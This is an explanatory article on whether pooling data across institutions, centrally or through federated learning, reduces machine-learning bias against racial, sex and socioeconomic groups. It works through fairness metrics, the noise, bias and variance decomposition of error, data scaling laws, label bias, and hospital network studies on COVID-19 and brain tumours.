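# Does pooling data from many institutions reduce bias against sensitive groups?

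## The claim that pooled data makes fairer models, and the terms needed to test it

Hospitals, schools and colleges use statistical models to predict which patients will develop a complication, which X-rays show disease, and which students are likely to leave without a degree. Developers build these models with machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the known outcomes in past records as closely as possible. What a model can learn therefore depends on whose records it learns from.

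Most institutions serve some groups more than others. A hospital in a mostly White county treats few Black patients, and an expensive private college enrols few poor students. A local model, which is trained on only one institution's records, may therefore work badly for people whom that institution rarely serves. A common proposed remedy is pooling, which means training one model on the records of several institutions. Developers can gather the records in one place to train a centralised model, or use federated learning, which leaves the records where they are and combines only what each institution's computer has learned. Advocates expect pooled models to be more accurate, and many also expect them to be less biased across sensitive attributes, which are characteristics such as race, ethnicity, sex or socioeconomic status that should not leave people worse off.

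### The argument for pooling

The argument is that a single institution serves a narrow population, while joint training draws on a wider one, so the joint model works better for people who are rare at any one site.

There is good evidence that the usual training data is narrow. *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, draws on a survey of more than 70 studies that used US patient data to train diagnostic algorithms. The data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or nothing from the other 47 states. Genetics has a similar problem. *Efficacy of federated learning on genomic data* points out that most health data comes from people of European descent, which biases models towards Europeans, and concludes that federated learning can reduce this bias by bringing in smaller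 datasets from other ancestries.

The fullest case that learning across institutions reduces bias comes from Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in the position paper *The future of digital health with federated learning*. They argue that a clinician usually sees only a subgroup of the population and may form skewed ideas about how likely a disease is. Systems that learn across institutions are "potentially able to yield even less biased decisions" because their data covers more of the population. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), who created *FairFedMed*, a set of eye scans and chest X-rays for testing such systems, also write that federated learning has a "structural potential" to promote fairness between demographic groups.

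Both statements are about potential, and the argument is weakest in its last step, from diverse data to fairer models. Pooling can widen the range of people in the data without balancing it. If Black patients make up 5% of the records at each of ten similarly sized hospitals, pooling yields about ten times as many Black patients as one hospital has, but they still make up 5% of the records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* also notes that biases exist even in algorithms that learned from diverse populations, because the records reflect long-standing disparities.

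### Working at new institutions and working for every group

"Works better for under-represented people" can mean that the model keeps its accuracy at an institution that took no part in training, which is generalisation. It can also mean that the model performs about as well for Black patients as for White ones, or for women as for men, which is group fairness. Writers on pooling often confuse the two, partly because both are called "fairness". Li and colleagues distinguish site fairness, meaning consistent performance across the participating institutions, from group fairness, meaning consistent performance across demographic groups. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that 19 dealt with differences between institutions and 22 with differences between patient groups. Only four looked at combinations of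 characteristics, such as older Black women.

*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a small simulation that compared local models with a federated one at four hospitals with 98 to 242 patients each. Accuracy rose at all four, most of all at the two smallest, and the standard deviation of accuracy between hospitals fell from 3.21 to 1.42 percentage points. The researchers call this fairness, reasoning that a patient would get similar care at whichever hospital they visit. It is a real gain for small hospitals, but a hospital's overall accuracy doesn't show how the errors are divided between men and women.

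A model can fail to generalise because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it learned from and the data it is used on. *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury* tested centralised and federated models at a specialised neuroscience hospital outside the training network. Delirium after surgery occurred in 5.7% of patients there, compared with 13.8% in the development data, and this shift caused both kinds of model to overestimate the risk. Such a shift can harm every group at the new hospital equally, so poor generalisation is distinct from bias against a particular group.

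Suppose that at every hospital in a network 80% of patients belong to group X and 20% to group Y, and that the model is right for 90% of X and 65% of Y. Its accuracy is then 85% at every hospital, so site fairness is perfect even though the model is 25 points less accurate for Y than for X.

Now suppose instead that the model serves both groups equally well within each hospital, but is right 90% of the time at hospital one and 70% at hospital two. The hospitals are the same size. Nine in ten patients at hospital one belong to X, and nine in ten at hospital two belong to Y. Across the network, the model is right for 88% of X and 72% of Y. This 16-point gap exists even though neither hospital has a gap between groups, and raising accuracy at hospital two to 90% would close it. So improving accuracy at weak sites can narrow the gap between groups, to the degree that the groups attend different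 institutions.

### How an institution comes to stand for race and class

In the United States they often do. A proxy is a feature from which a sensitive attribute can be partly inferred. A hospital's identity can become a proxy through its patients, its funding and quality of care, and the marks its equipment and staff leave in the data.

The most direct route is through which hospitals people attend. *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals* (Holaday, Kung and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that 12% of hospitals accounted for half of all 2019 hospital stays by Black patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. In its own sample of 8,735 older patients, 43.1% of Black patients' stays were in hospitals that disproportionately serve Black people, against 9.8% of White patients' stays. These hospitals also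 differ by class, with 29.6% of their patients having Medicaid, the insurance for people on low incomes, as well as Medicare, compared with 15.8% elsewhere.

The sample also provides an estimate of how well a patient's hospital predicts their race. Black patients made up 8.7% of the whole sample, 27.8% of patients in Black-serving hospitals, and 5.7% of patients elsewhere. The type of hospital is therefore strong evidence of a patient's race, but far from conclusive, since 59% of patients in Black-serving hospitals were White.

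*Use of hospitals in the New York City Metropolitan Region, by race* lists several causes of this sorting: distance, which depends on residential segregation; insurance, which depends on work and income; and language, culture and religion. Holaday and colleagues found that patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods had about twice the odds of going to a Black-serving hospital as patients from the least deprived, after adjusting for race, insurance and region. In education, the college on an application form can likewise stand in for race and family income.

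Hospitals that admit many Black patients also tend to have lower revenue and quality ratings. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) compared the tenth of US hospitals with the highest share of Black inpatients with all the others. Revenue from patient care averaged $1,736 per patient day in the first group and $2,213 in the second. Adjusting for case mix and type of hospital reduced the difference to $283. *The association between local hospital segregation and hospital quality for medicare enrollees* (Akré, Chyn and colleagues, 2025) examined whether each of 2,163 hospitals admitted more Black patients than expected from the area within a 30-minute drive. For every 10 points of over-representation, the likelihood that a hospital had only one or two of the five stars in the federal quality rating was 7.9 percentage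 points higher, or 6.0 points with further controls. The mortality component of the rating showed no such pattern.

Tong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating site-of-care-related racial disparities in kidney graft failure*, tried to measure whether the place of treatment changes what happens to kidney transplant patients, using registry records of 39,043 adults treated at 73 US centres over ten years. Black patients were very unevenly distributed across centres. They made up 42.7% of all patients, but more than 72% at the fifth of centres with the highest share and less than 14% at the fifth with the lowest, according to a companion brief, *Quantifying Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Kidney Graft Failure Rates Using US Registry Data* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

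Tong and colleagues used only aggregated figures from each of 73 centres to fit a statistical model in which patient characteristics had the same effects everywhere and each centre had its own separate effect. They then recalculated the expected outcomes of Black patients as if they had gone to the centres in the same proportions as White patients. On that assumption, there would have been 38 fewer deaths or graft failures per 10,000 Black patients in the first year (95% confidence interval 35 to 40), or about 63 fewer among the 16,688 Black patients in the data. Zhang and colleagues did the same calculation for survival time and found a tiny average gain of 0.24 days over the first year.

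The effect was larger for COVID-19. David Asch and colleagues, in *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates* (2021), ran a similar simulation for 10,758 Black Medicare patients. The share who died in hospital within 30 days or left for a hospice would have fallen from 13.48% to 12.23% if they had gone to the hospitals where White patients went.

These simulations assume that a centre's effect comes from the centre itself and would apply to any patient who moved there. If Black patients at some centres arrived sicker in ways that the records miss, part of the "centre effect" is really a patient effect. Even if only part of it is genuine, anyone building a prediction model faces an awkward choice, because the centre is informative about both risk and race. Leaving it out loses information about risk, but including it can make the model treat patients differently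 by race even though race is not an input.

The least obvious route to bias is through the technical traces that institutions leave in their data. Hospitals buy different scanners, use different codes for the same condition and order tests at different rates. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* identifies differing information systems and practice patterns as a considerable challenge for joint work on health records. The way a laboratory prepares cancer slides, for example, can reveal the hospital and, through it, something about the patient's ancestry. A model can use such traces as a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the condition of interest. If one hospital in a network treats much sicker patients than the rest, a model can score well by recognising that hospital's scanner.

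Pooling data can make the scanner predictive. In records from one hospital with one scanner, the scanner is the same for every patient, so it predicts nothing. When developers combine records from ten hospitals, the scanner differs between patients in ways that correlate with race, income and quality of care.

### Local, centralised and federated training

A local model and a centralised model go through the same training procedure on different amounts of data. Federated learning needs more explanation. The standard method, federated averaging, proceeds in rounds, usually with a central server as coordinator. At the start of a round the server sends the current global model to every hospital. Each hospital trains that model a little further on its own patients, which pulls the parameters towards whatever fits its own records. It sends the altered parameters back, and the patient records stay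 behind. The server then averages the returned parameters, giving each hospital a weight in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that hospital $k$ returns in the round, $n_k$ is its number of records, $n$ is the total number of records at all $K$ hospitals, and $w_{t+1}$ is the new global model, the starting point for the next round.

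Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and the shared model's coefficient for blood pressure starts the round at 0.50. After local training, the hospitals return values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. The new global value, weighted by record count, is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.49. A value near 0.10 fits the smallest hospital's patients better, but the shared value has barely moved in that direction. If most of the network's Black patients go to that hospital, its small weight in the average is a fairness problem.

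A centralised model would not escape this. Rieke and colleagues define the general aim of federated learning as minimising a weighted sum of local losses, a loss being a measure of how wrong the predictions are. With weights of $n_k/n$, and with each local loss an average over that hospital's own records, the sum works out as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

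where $\ell_i$ is the error on patient $i$. The right-hand side is the average error over all patients, which is what ordinary centralised training minimises. In practice the two drift apart somewhat, because hospitals take many training steps between averages, and Rieke and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens as local training gets longer. But standard federated averaging aims at the same target as centralised training, so one would expect any gain in fairness to come from the wider data. Developers can change the target by changing the weights. Mir and colleagues describe methods that set each institution's weight by how well the model performs there instead of by how much data it supplies.

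Federation makes bias harder to find. The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) warns organisations that sites may differ in their ethnic make-up without this being visible from the coordinating server. Each hospital therefore has to compute its results by group and report them.

### Measuring the gap between groups

A fairness gap is the difference between demographic groups in a stated measure of a model's performance or output. The choice of measure matters. For example, suppose a model flags patients who may have a disease, and a later test shows who had it.

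| | Group A (1,000 patients) | Group B (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 160 | 36 |
| Ill, missed | 40 | 24 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 21 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 720 | 119 |

Equalised odds requires errors to be equally common in both groups, among ill people and among healthy people. The model correctly flags 80% of the ill people in group A (160 of 200) and 60% in group B (36 of 60). It wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in A and 15% in B. The equalised-odds difference is usually defined as the larger of the two gaps, which here is 20 percentage points.

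Demographic parity compares how often the model flags people in each group, whether or not they are ill. The model flags 24% of group A and 28.5% of group B, a gap of 4.5 points, so it looks nearly fair by this measure even though it misses twice as large a share of the ill people in B as in A. A perfect model would have a larger gap of 10 points, because it would flag exactly the people who are ill, 20% of A and 30% of B. Demographic parity suits cases where people think groups should receive a benefit at equal rates, but it is a poor guide to diagnosis. Even so, Mir and colleagues found that demographic parity and equalised odds are among the measures that researchers on federated healthcare models use most.

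Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate. The model is right for 88% of group A and 77.5% of group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 86% overall. This is a useful check on the gap measures, because a gap can also shrink when the model gets worse for the better-served group. But it can make a poor model look better than it is, since a model that never flagged anybody would still be right for 70% of group B.

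All of these depend on the threshold developers set for a flag, but AUC does not. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two ill people in group B have scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy people have 0.5 and 0.2, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC gap is the difference between group A's AUC and group B's. Because AUC measures only ranking within a group, the gap can miss differences in who gets flagged. If every score in group B were halved, its AUC would stay at 0.75, but nobody in the group would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

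Checking calibration by group shows whether a model misstates the risk for any group. A model is calibrated by group when its predicted risks match the actual rates of the outcome within each group. Of the people to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% in each group should fall ill. If 20 of 100 such people in group A fall ill and 15 of 50 in group B do, the model is right about A but understates the risk for B, where the true rate is 30%.

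One model also cannot always satisfy every measure. Suppose the developers changed the model in the table so that group B had the same error rates as group A. It would then catch 48 of B's 60 ill patients and wrongly flag 14 of the 140 healthy ones, so 77% of the flagged people in B would be ill. In group A the share is 67%, so a doctor should interpret the same flag differently for each group. When error rates are equal, this difference arises whenever illness is more common in one group, unless the model raises no false alarms.

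## Which gaps more data can close, and which it cannot

Pooling gives a model more records to learn from, but whether that narrows a fairness gap depends on why the model makes more mistakes for one group. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Extra records of the same kind reduce only the variance.

### Noise, bias and variance

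Among patients whose records show the same age, diagnoses and test results, some will die in hospital and some will survive, for reasons the records leave out. Noise is the error that remains even when a model makes the best possible prediction from the features it has. If doctors order fewer tests for poorer patients, the records contain less information about those patients and the noise is higher for them. Reducing this noise requires better features, not just more patients with the same ones.

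Bias here means how far a type of model's predictions, averaged over many possible training sets, are from the best possible predictions. This is separate from prejudice. A model that can only fit straight lines will misjudge a risk that climbs steeply after age 70, however many records it has, and a group with many old people will bear most of that error. A more flexible model reduces this bias.

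Variance is the error that comes from learning from a particular sample. Two models trained on different random samples of 300 patients will disagree about many people, but with 30,000 patients each they would agree about nearly everyone. Variance tends to affect small groups most, and more records reduce it.

For a group $a$, Chen and colleagues write the expected error, averaged over the training sets that might have turned up, as

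$$\overline{\gamma}_a = \overline{N}_a + \overline{B}_a + \overline{V}_a$$

with $\overline{N}$ for noise, $\overline{B}$ for bias and $\overline{V}$ for variance. Let $\Delta N$ be one group's noise minus the other's, and let $\Delta B$ and $\Delta V$ be the same differences in bias and variance. The fairness gap is then

$$\text{gap} = |\Delta N + \Delta B + \Delta V|$$

The formula holds for squared error, the overall error rate, and false positives and false negatives separately. For yes/no predictions, its terms have correction weights because an unstable model is sometimes right by chance.

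Suppose a model's error is 0.13 for group X (0.10 noise, 0.02 bias and 0.01 variance) and 0.25 for group Y (0.12 noise, 0.05 bias and 0.08 variance), a gap of 0.12. Unlimited records would remove the variance for both groups and reduce the gap to 0.05. A more flexible model might remove the 0.03 that comes from bias, but closing the last 0.02, which comes from noise, would require better features.

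Differences in noise and variance can also cancel. If group X's noise is 0.05 higher and group Y's variance is 0.05 higher, the model looks fair on a small dataset. As records accumulate, a gap of 0.05 opens even though neither group's error has risen. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors without more information, unless it accepts more bias or variance than the best possible model.

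Pooling can even raise the other two terms, noise and bias. A shared model normally uses only the features that every hospital records, so a hospital that measures more than its partners loses information, which adds noise. If blood pressure predicts an outcome strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, a model with a single coefficient for blood pressure will fit neither well, which adds bias.

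Chen and colleagues estimated the terms on census records of 32,561 Americans. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and left sex out of the features. On the full data, the model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, a gap of 6 percentage points. The gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. Curves fitted to the results put it at about 4 points with unlimited records from the same population, so roughly two thirds of it would remain however many were collected. The model also wrongly marked 11.1% of the lower-earning men as high earners, against 3.3% of the women. That gap was already at its estimated limit of about 8 points.

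Much of what remains looks like noise. One method of estimating the unavoidable error gave 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. The researchers then looked for groups where the gap was widest. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. They suggest this is because the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories would help more than data on more people.

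In a study of clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital, some differences in error between five ethnic groups shrank as the training set grew. But White patients, 70.8% of the sample, did not have the lowest error, so a group's size alone doesn't determine how well a model serves it.

### How a group's error falls as its records grow

In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues also tried a separate model for each group, and the error rose for both, because each model had fewer people to learn from. A group therefore gains something from other people's records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put a number on this with a scaling law, a formula for how error changes with the amount of data:

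$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training records from group $g$, and $n$ is the total across all groups. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set how much each count matters, and the exponents $p$ and $q$ set how fast the two terms shrink. The floor $\delta_g$ is the noise and bias that would remain with unlimited data.

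To see why there are two terms, suppose blood pressure raises risk by the same amount for everyone, but two groups start from different baseline risks. Everyone's records help estimate the effect of blood pressure, but only a group's own records can help estimate its baseline.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets by training models on many subsets that varied in size and make-up. One dataset held photographs of skin lesions to be classified as benign or malignant, with patients split into those aged 55 and over and those under 55. Error was one minus AUC. For the older patients, the fit gave $\sigma_g = 0.61$ and $p = 0.20$, with the other two terms close to zero.

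Suppose one hospital has 300 records from group Y and 2,700 from group X, and both groups follow that curve. Y's error is 0.61² × 300^−0.20 = 0.119, which gives an AUC of 0.881. The same formula gives X an AUC of 0.923. Pooling ten such hospitals gives 3,000 records from Y and 27,000 from X. Y's AUC rises to 0.925 and X's to 0.952, so the gap falls from 0.042 to 0.027.

This favours pooling, because the gap shrinks by 37% even though Y still makes up only a tenth of the records. The calculation extends well beyond the few thousand images used for the fit, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. It mainly shows that error falls slowly, since ten times the data removes about a third of it.

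How much a group gains from more of its own data depends heavily on the exponent. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, the fitted exponent for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal pictures would cut the error that depends on them by 66%. For women in the census income data, the exponent was 0.018, so ten times as many women's records would cut the corresponding error by only 4%. The women's error depended mostly on the total number of records, so anyone's records would have helped. For the older skin patients, the total had practically no effect, so joining a network that supplied only younger patients would have done practically nothing for them.

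The fits are fragile. Rolf and colleagues tested whether they could use a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to decide how to divide a larger collection between two genres. On average, the recommended division reduced the error on the worse-served genre. But over ten random pilots, the recommended share of one genre in a collection of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%. They advise against reading the fitted constants too literally.

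If groups are equally hard to learn about, the training set that minimises error for the *whole population* includes small groups at more than their share of the population. With $p = 0.5$ and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the formula puts the best share at about 19%. Pooling ten similar hospitals leaves the group's share at 10%, but recruiting hospitals that mainly serve the group would raise it.

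This arithmetic assumes that new records from a group come from the same distribution as the old ones, as if the hospital had kept admitting the same kinds of patients, examining them in the same way and coding them by the same rules. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption when they extend their curves. Pooling almost inevitably breaks this assumption, since the 2,700 additional patients from group Y come from nine other hospitals. How much the arithmetic overstates the gain depends on how much those hospitals differ from the original one, which researchers can try to measure beforehand with statistics such as mean discrepancy, a distance between the average features of two datasets.

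Rolf and colleagues found that adding a data source can make a model worse. Their skin photographs came from several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), all of them benign. A model trained on everything had an AUC of 0.890 on test images from the other studies. When they left SONIC out, the AUC rose to 0.905. They attribute such effects partly to the different rates of malignancy in the studies. A model could also learn to recognize images from an all-benign source and label them benign without using the features of the lesion.

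### When more of a group's records changes little

The law also assumes that a group's own records matter. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The datasets included chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The groups included some defined by sex, age or ethnicity and others defined by the type or source of the image.

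For some groups, their share of the data at this stage of training made no difference to accuracy. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether this stage included only them or none of them. The source of the images did matter for the skin model, which was almost 10% less accurate on one of its source datasets if it had trained on no images from that dataset. Neither a group's rarity in the earlier training data nor poor initial accuracy for the group reliably predicted whether more of its records would help.

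Their explanation concerns the internal representation, the list of numbers into which a model converts each image before it makes a prediction. If patients from two groups who have the same diagnosis end up with similar numbers, the model can apply what it learns from one group to the other. If the numbers differ, it needs examples of both. They prove a version of this for the case in which developers retrain only the last step of the model on two datasets that differ in group shares:

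$$|\text{Acc}'_a - \text{Acc}''_a| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}' - \text{Acc}''|$$

The left side is the change in accuracy for group $a$, and the last term is the change in overall accuracy. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two groups' representations among people with the same diagnosis. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can change the group's accuracy by at most four percentage points.

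In two large radiology models, the type of imaging procedure and the X-ray angle separated patients most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the training data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by two to three points.

These experiments understate how much missing groups would be harmed in practice, because in the main ones the model had already trained on a random sample of everybody before the groups' shares of the data changed. When Alloula and colleagues let the changed shares affect the whole model, the effects were up to ten times as strong, though they still followed the distance between groups. The ethnic comparison was only between White and non-White, which could hide differences among the non-White groups. Alloula and colleagues also found power-law fits like those of Rolf and colleagues too unstable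 to use, and fitted straight lines instead.

Still, the pattern fits how pooling works. If images differ more by where and how staff took them than by who the patients are, a model trained on a new hospital's data mainly learns to handle that hospital's kind of data. A group then benefits mostly through the hospitals its members attend.

### A gap that comes from where people are treated

Suppose hospitals A and B are the same size. At A, 80% of patients are Black and 20% are White, and at B the shares are reversed. Illness is equally common in both groups. Each hospital's local model treats both groups identically, with a sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) of 0.70 at A and 0.85 at B.

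Overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.73 for Black patients and 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.82 for White patients. The gap is nine points, even though each hospital has the same sensitivity for both groups. If joint training raises sensitivity at hospital A from 0.70 to 0.80 and leaves hospital B at 0.85, the overall figures become 0.81 and 0.84, and the gap falls to three points.

The gap in this example is the difference between the shares of Black and White patients who go to A (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) multiplied by the difference in sensitivity between the hospitals (0.15 before joint training and 0.05 after). If the same share of each group went to A, the first difference would be zero and there would be no gap of this kind for joint training to close.

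Patients are usually sorted less sharply across hospitals than in the example. In the Medicare sample of Holaday and colleagues, the share of stays in Black-serving hospitals was about 33 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. If a model's sensitivity were 15 points lower in those hospitals, the national gap in sensitivity would be about five points. Raising sensitivity there by ten points would cut the gap to under two.

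Pooling narrows the gap only if the model is weaker at the hospital where the disadvantaged group goes and joint training helps that hospital more than the other. If sensitivity rose to 0.80 at hospital A and 0.95 at hospital B, everybody would be better off, but the gap would return to nine points. Other hospitals' records must also be able to correct the weakness at A. They can make up for a shortage of records there, but they can't remove the noise that comes from giving patients fewer tests or using an old scanner that produces blurred images.

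A must also be large enough to influence the shared model during joint training. If A is a tenth of B's size, it could do worse with the shared model than with its own.

Joint training that raises A also does not correct unequal treatment within a hospital. If the joint model's sensitivity were five points lower for Black patients than for White patients at each hospital, the final gap would be eight points instead of three.

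### A label that is wrong in the same way everywhere

So far, error has meant disagreement with the label, the outcome recorded in the data. If the label is wrong for one group, a model can have no noise, bias or variance and still treat that group unfairly. Chen and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover historical bias in labels, and Rolf and colleagues warn that choosing the best mix of groups would miss the real goal if the label misrepresents some of them.

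A well-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

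The algorithm was meant to find people with great health needs. Its label was how much insurers and patients would spend on a person's care in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally cost more and the cost data was available. But the health system spends $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include poorer people's difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

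The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the algorithm would have passed a fairness check based on calibration against cost. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

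Adding more institutions would not have reduced the bias, because this algorithm was already trained on national data. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

Changing the label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same patients, features and training process, but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic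 illness. The three groups accounted for similar shares of total cost and illness.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the harm of wrong labels with the harm of missing people. They used seven public datasets and altered only the training data. In some runs they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, as happens when doctors overlook an illness. They measured the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that the model identified. The table shows five of their eight comparisons.

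| Task and groups | Original data | Group absent from training | 20% of the group's positives mislabelled | All mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, women and men | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women and men | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, dark and light skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Employment, other ethnicities and White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
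| No reoffending, Black and White | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

In six of the eight comparisons on the chest X-ray and skin data, when a fifth of the group's positive cases were mislabelled, the gap was smaller with the group left out than with it included. Only one of those six differences was larger than the variation between runs, so this is weak evidence that adding badly labelled records does harm, and better evidence that adding them does little good.

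Wrong labels widened the gap most when the other features revealed the group. A model could tell women from men using the chest X-rays alone, with an AUC of 0.998, and the gap in that data grew to 0.48. In the employment data, the AUC for ethnicity was 0.68 and the gap barely changed. A model must be able to recognise a group to learn that its members are "healthier" than they are. When records are combined, the hospital each one came from can help the model do this.

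Pooling can help more when only some institutions mislabel. If one of ten similar hospitals overlooks 40% of the ill people in a group and the other nine overlook none, only 4% of the group's ill people are mislabelled in the combined data, and a joint model may correct the first hospital's errors. But it may also learn to recognise that hospital's records and repeat the errors there. Testing against the hospital's own labels would not reveal this, because a model that repeated the errors would score higher than one that corrected them.

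## Hospital networks that trained shared models

The strongest evidence for joint training comes from groups of hospitals that built a shared model and compared it with models each hospital trained alone. Several of these networks report large gains, mainly for hospitals with few records.

### Oxygen for COVID-19 patients and the outlines of brain tumours

Early in the pandemic, emergency doctors had to judge which COVID-19 patients would soon need a ventilator. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for this, built with 20 institutions on four continents and 16,148 cases. The model used a patient's first chest X-ray and about twenty items from the medical record, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, to predict the oxygen support the patient would need 24 and 72 hours later. Its score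 ranged from 0 for no support to 1 for death, with 0.75 for a ventilator.

Each institution set aside a fifth of its cases for testing. On its own institution's test cases, the average local model had an AUC of 0.795 for the 24-hour prediction, compared with 0.920 for the federated model. The local models did much worse on other institutions' patients, averaging 0.667 across all the test sets. The federated model also worked at three Massachusetts hospitals that had supplied no training data. At the largest of them, it identified 95% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within 24 hours and correctly marked 88% of the rest as lower risk.

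The rise in average AUC from 0.795 to 0.920 overstates the gain for a typical patient, because the average weights every site equally. According to the paper's supplement, sites ranged from 24 to 2,994 cases. The five smallest together had 280 cases, under 2% of the total, but could account for up to a quarter of the average. A site with 24 cases tests its model on about five patients, so its AUC depends largely on chance. The AUC for predicting any need for extra oxygen rose by only about 0.01 at the largest site, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 at a site with 853 cases.

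Small sites did benefit from federated training. One had 99 cases, nearly all mild, so its local model had hardly any severe cases to learn from. The federated model was better at identifying the two severe cases in that site's test set and raised far fewer false alarms.

Dayan and colleagues reason that joint training should help under-represented populations and age groups in the same way, but they did not test this on demographic groups. They also describe a problem with the label that adding more sites would not fix. Early in the pandemic, doctors gave many patients high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the treatment recorded was not always the treatment needed. If doctors did this more readily for some groups than for equally sick patients in others, the model would have learned to predict greater need in those groups.

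The other founding demonstration is larger and deals with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The disease affects about three people in 100,000, so no single hospital sees enough cases to train a reliable model. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline the tumour, using MRI scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 units and they share 80, the score is 0.8.

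For the tumour core, the part that matters to surgeons, the final model scored 33% higher than the starting model on test cases from the participating sites and 27% higher at six sites that took no part in training. The starting model had learned from only 231 public cases, so these figures show the benefit of training on thousands of cases instead of a few hundred, but not how much a hospital gains over training alone. In the closest comparison to that, Pati and colleagues started from the same public model, trained it separately at each of the four largest sites, which had more than 200 cases each, and combined the four resulting models. The federated model did not differ significantly from this combination.

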